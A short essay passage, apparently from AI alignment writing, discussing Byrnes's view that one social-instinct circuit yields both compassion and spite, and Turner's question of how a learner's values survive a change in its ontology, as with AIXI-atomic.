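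Even when people form the concept of a person normally, the motives they attach to it vary. Byrnes thinks human social instincts range from kind to cruel, and that nearly all of them use the same brief, involuntary sense of what someone else is feeling. On his account, a single circuit produces compassion for people we like and spite towards people we hate. Sharing a friend's distress may lead someone to help the friend or avoid them. Human development is therefore much better evidence that a crude cue can give an agent the concept of a person than that it can make the agent care about people in general.

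People usually go on loving their dogs after they learn that dogs are made of cells, which AIXI-atomic could not have done. One commenter on Turner's essay suggests that a learner always has many overlapping ways of describing the same things, rather than a single ontology, and that its values spread across them long before it hears about cells. Turner says he doesn't know how this works, though he doubts that genes specify it. The experiments on infants and animals can't settle the question, because none of them follows a learner through a change in its theory of what people or animals are.
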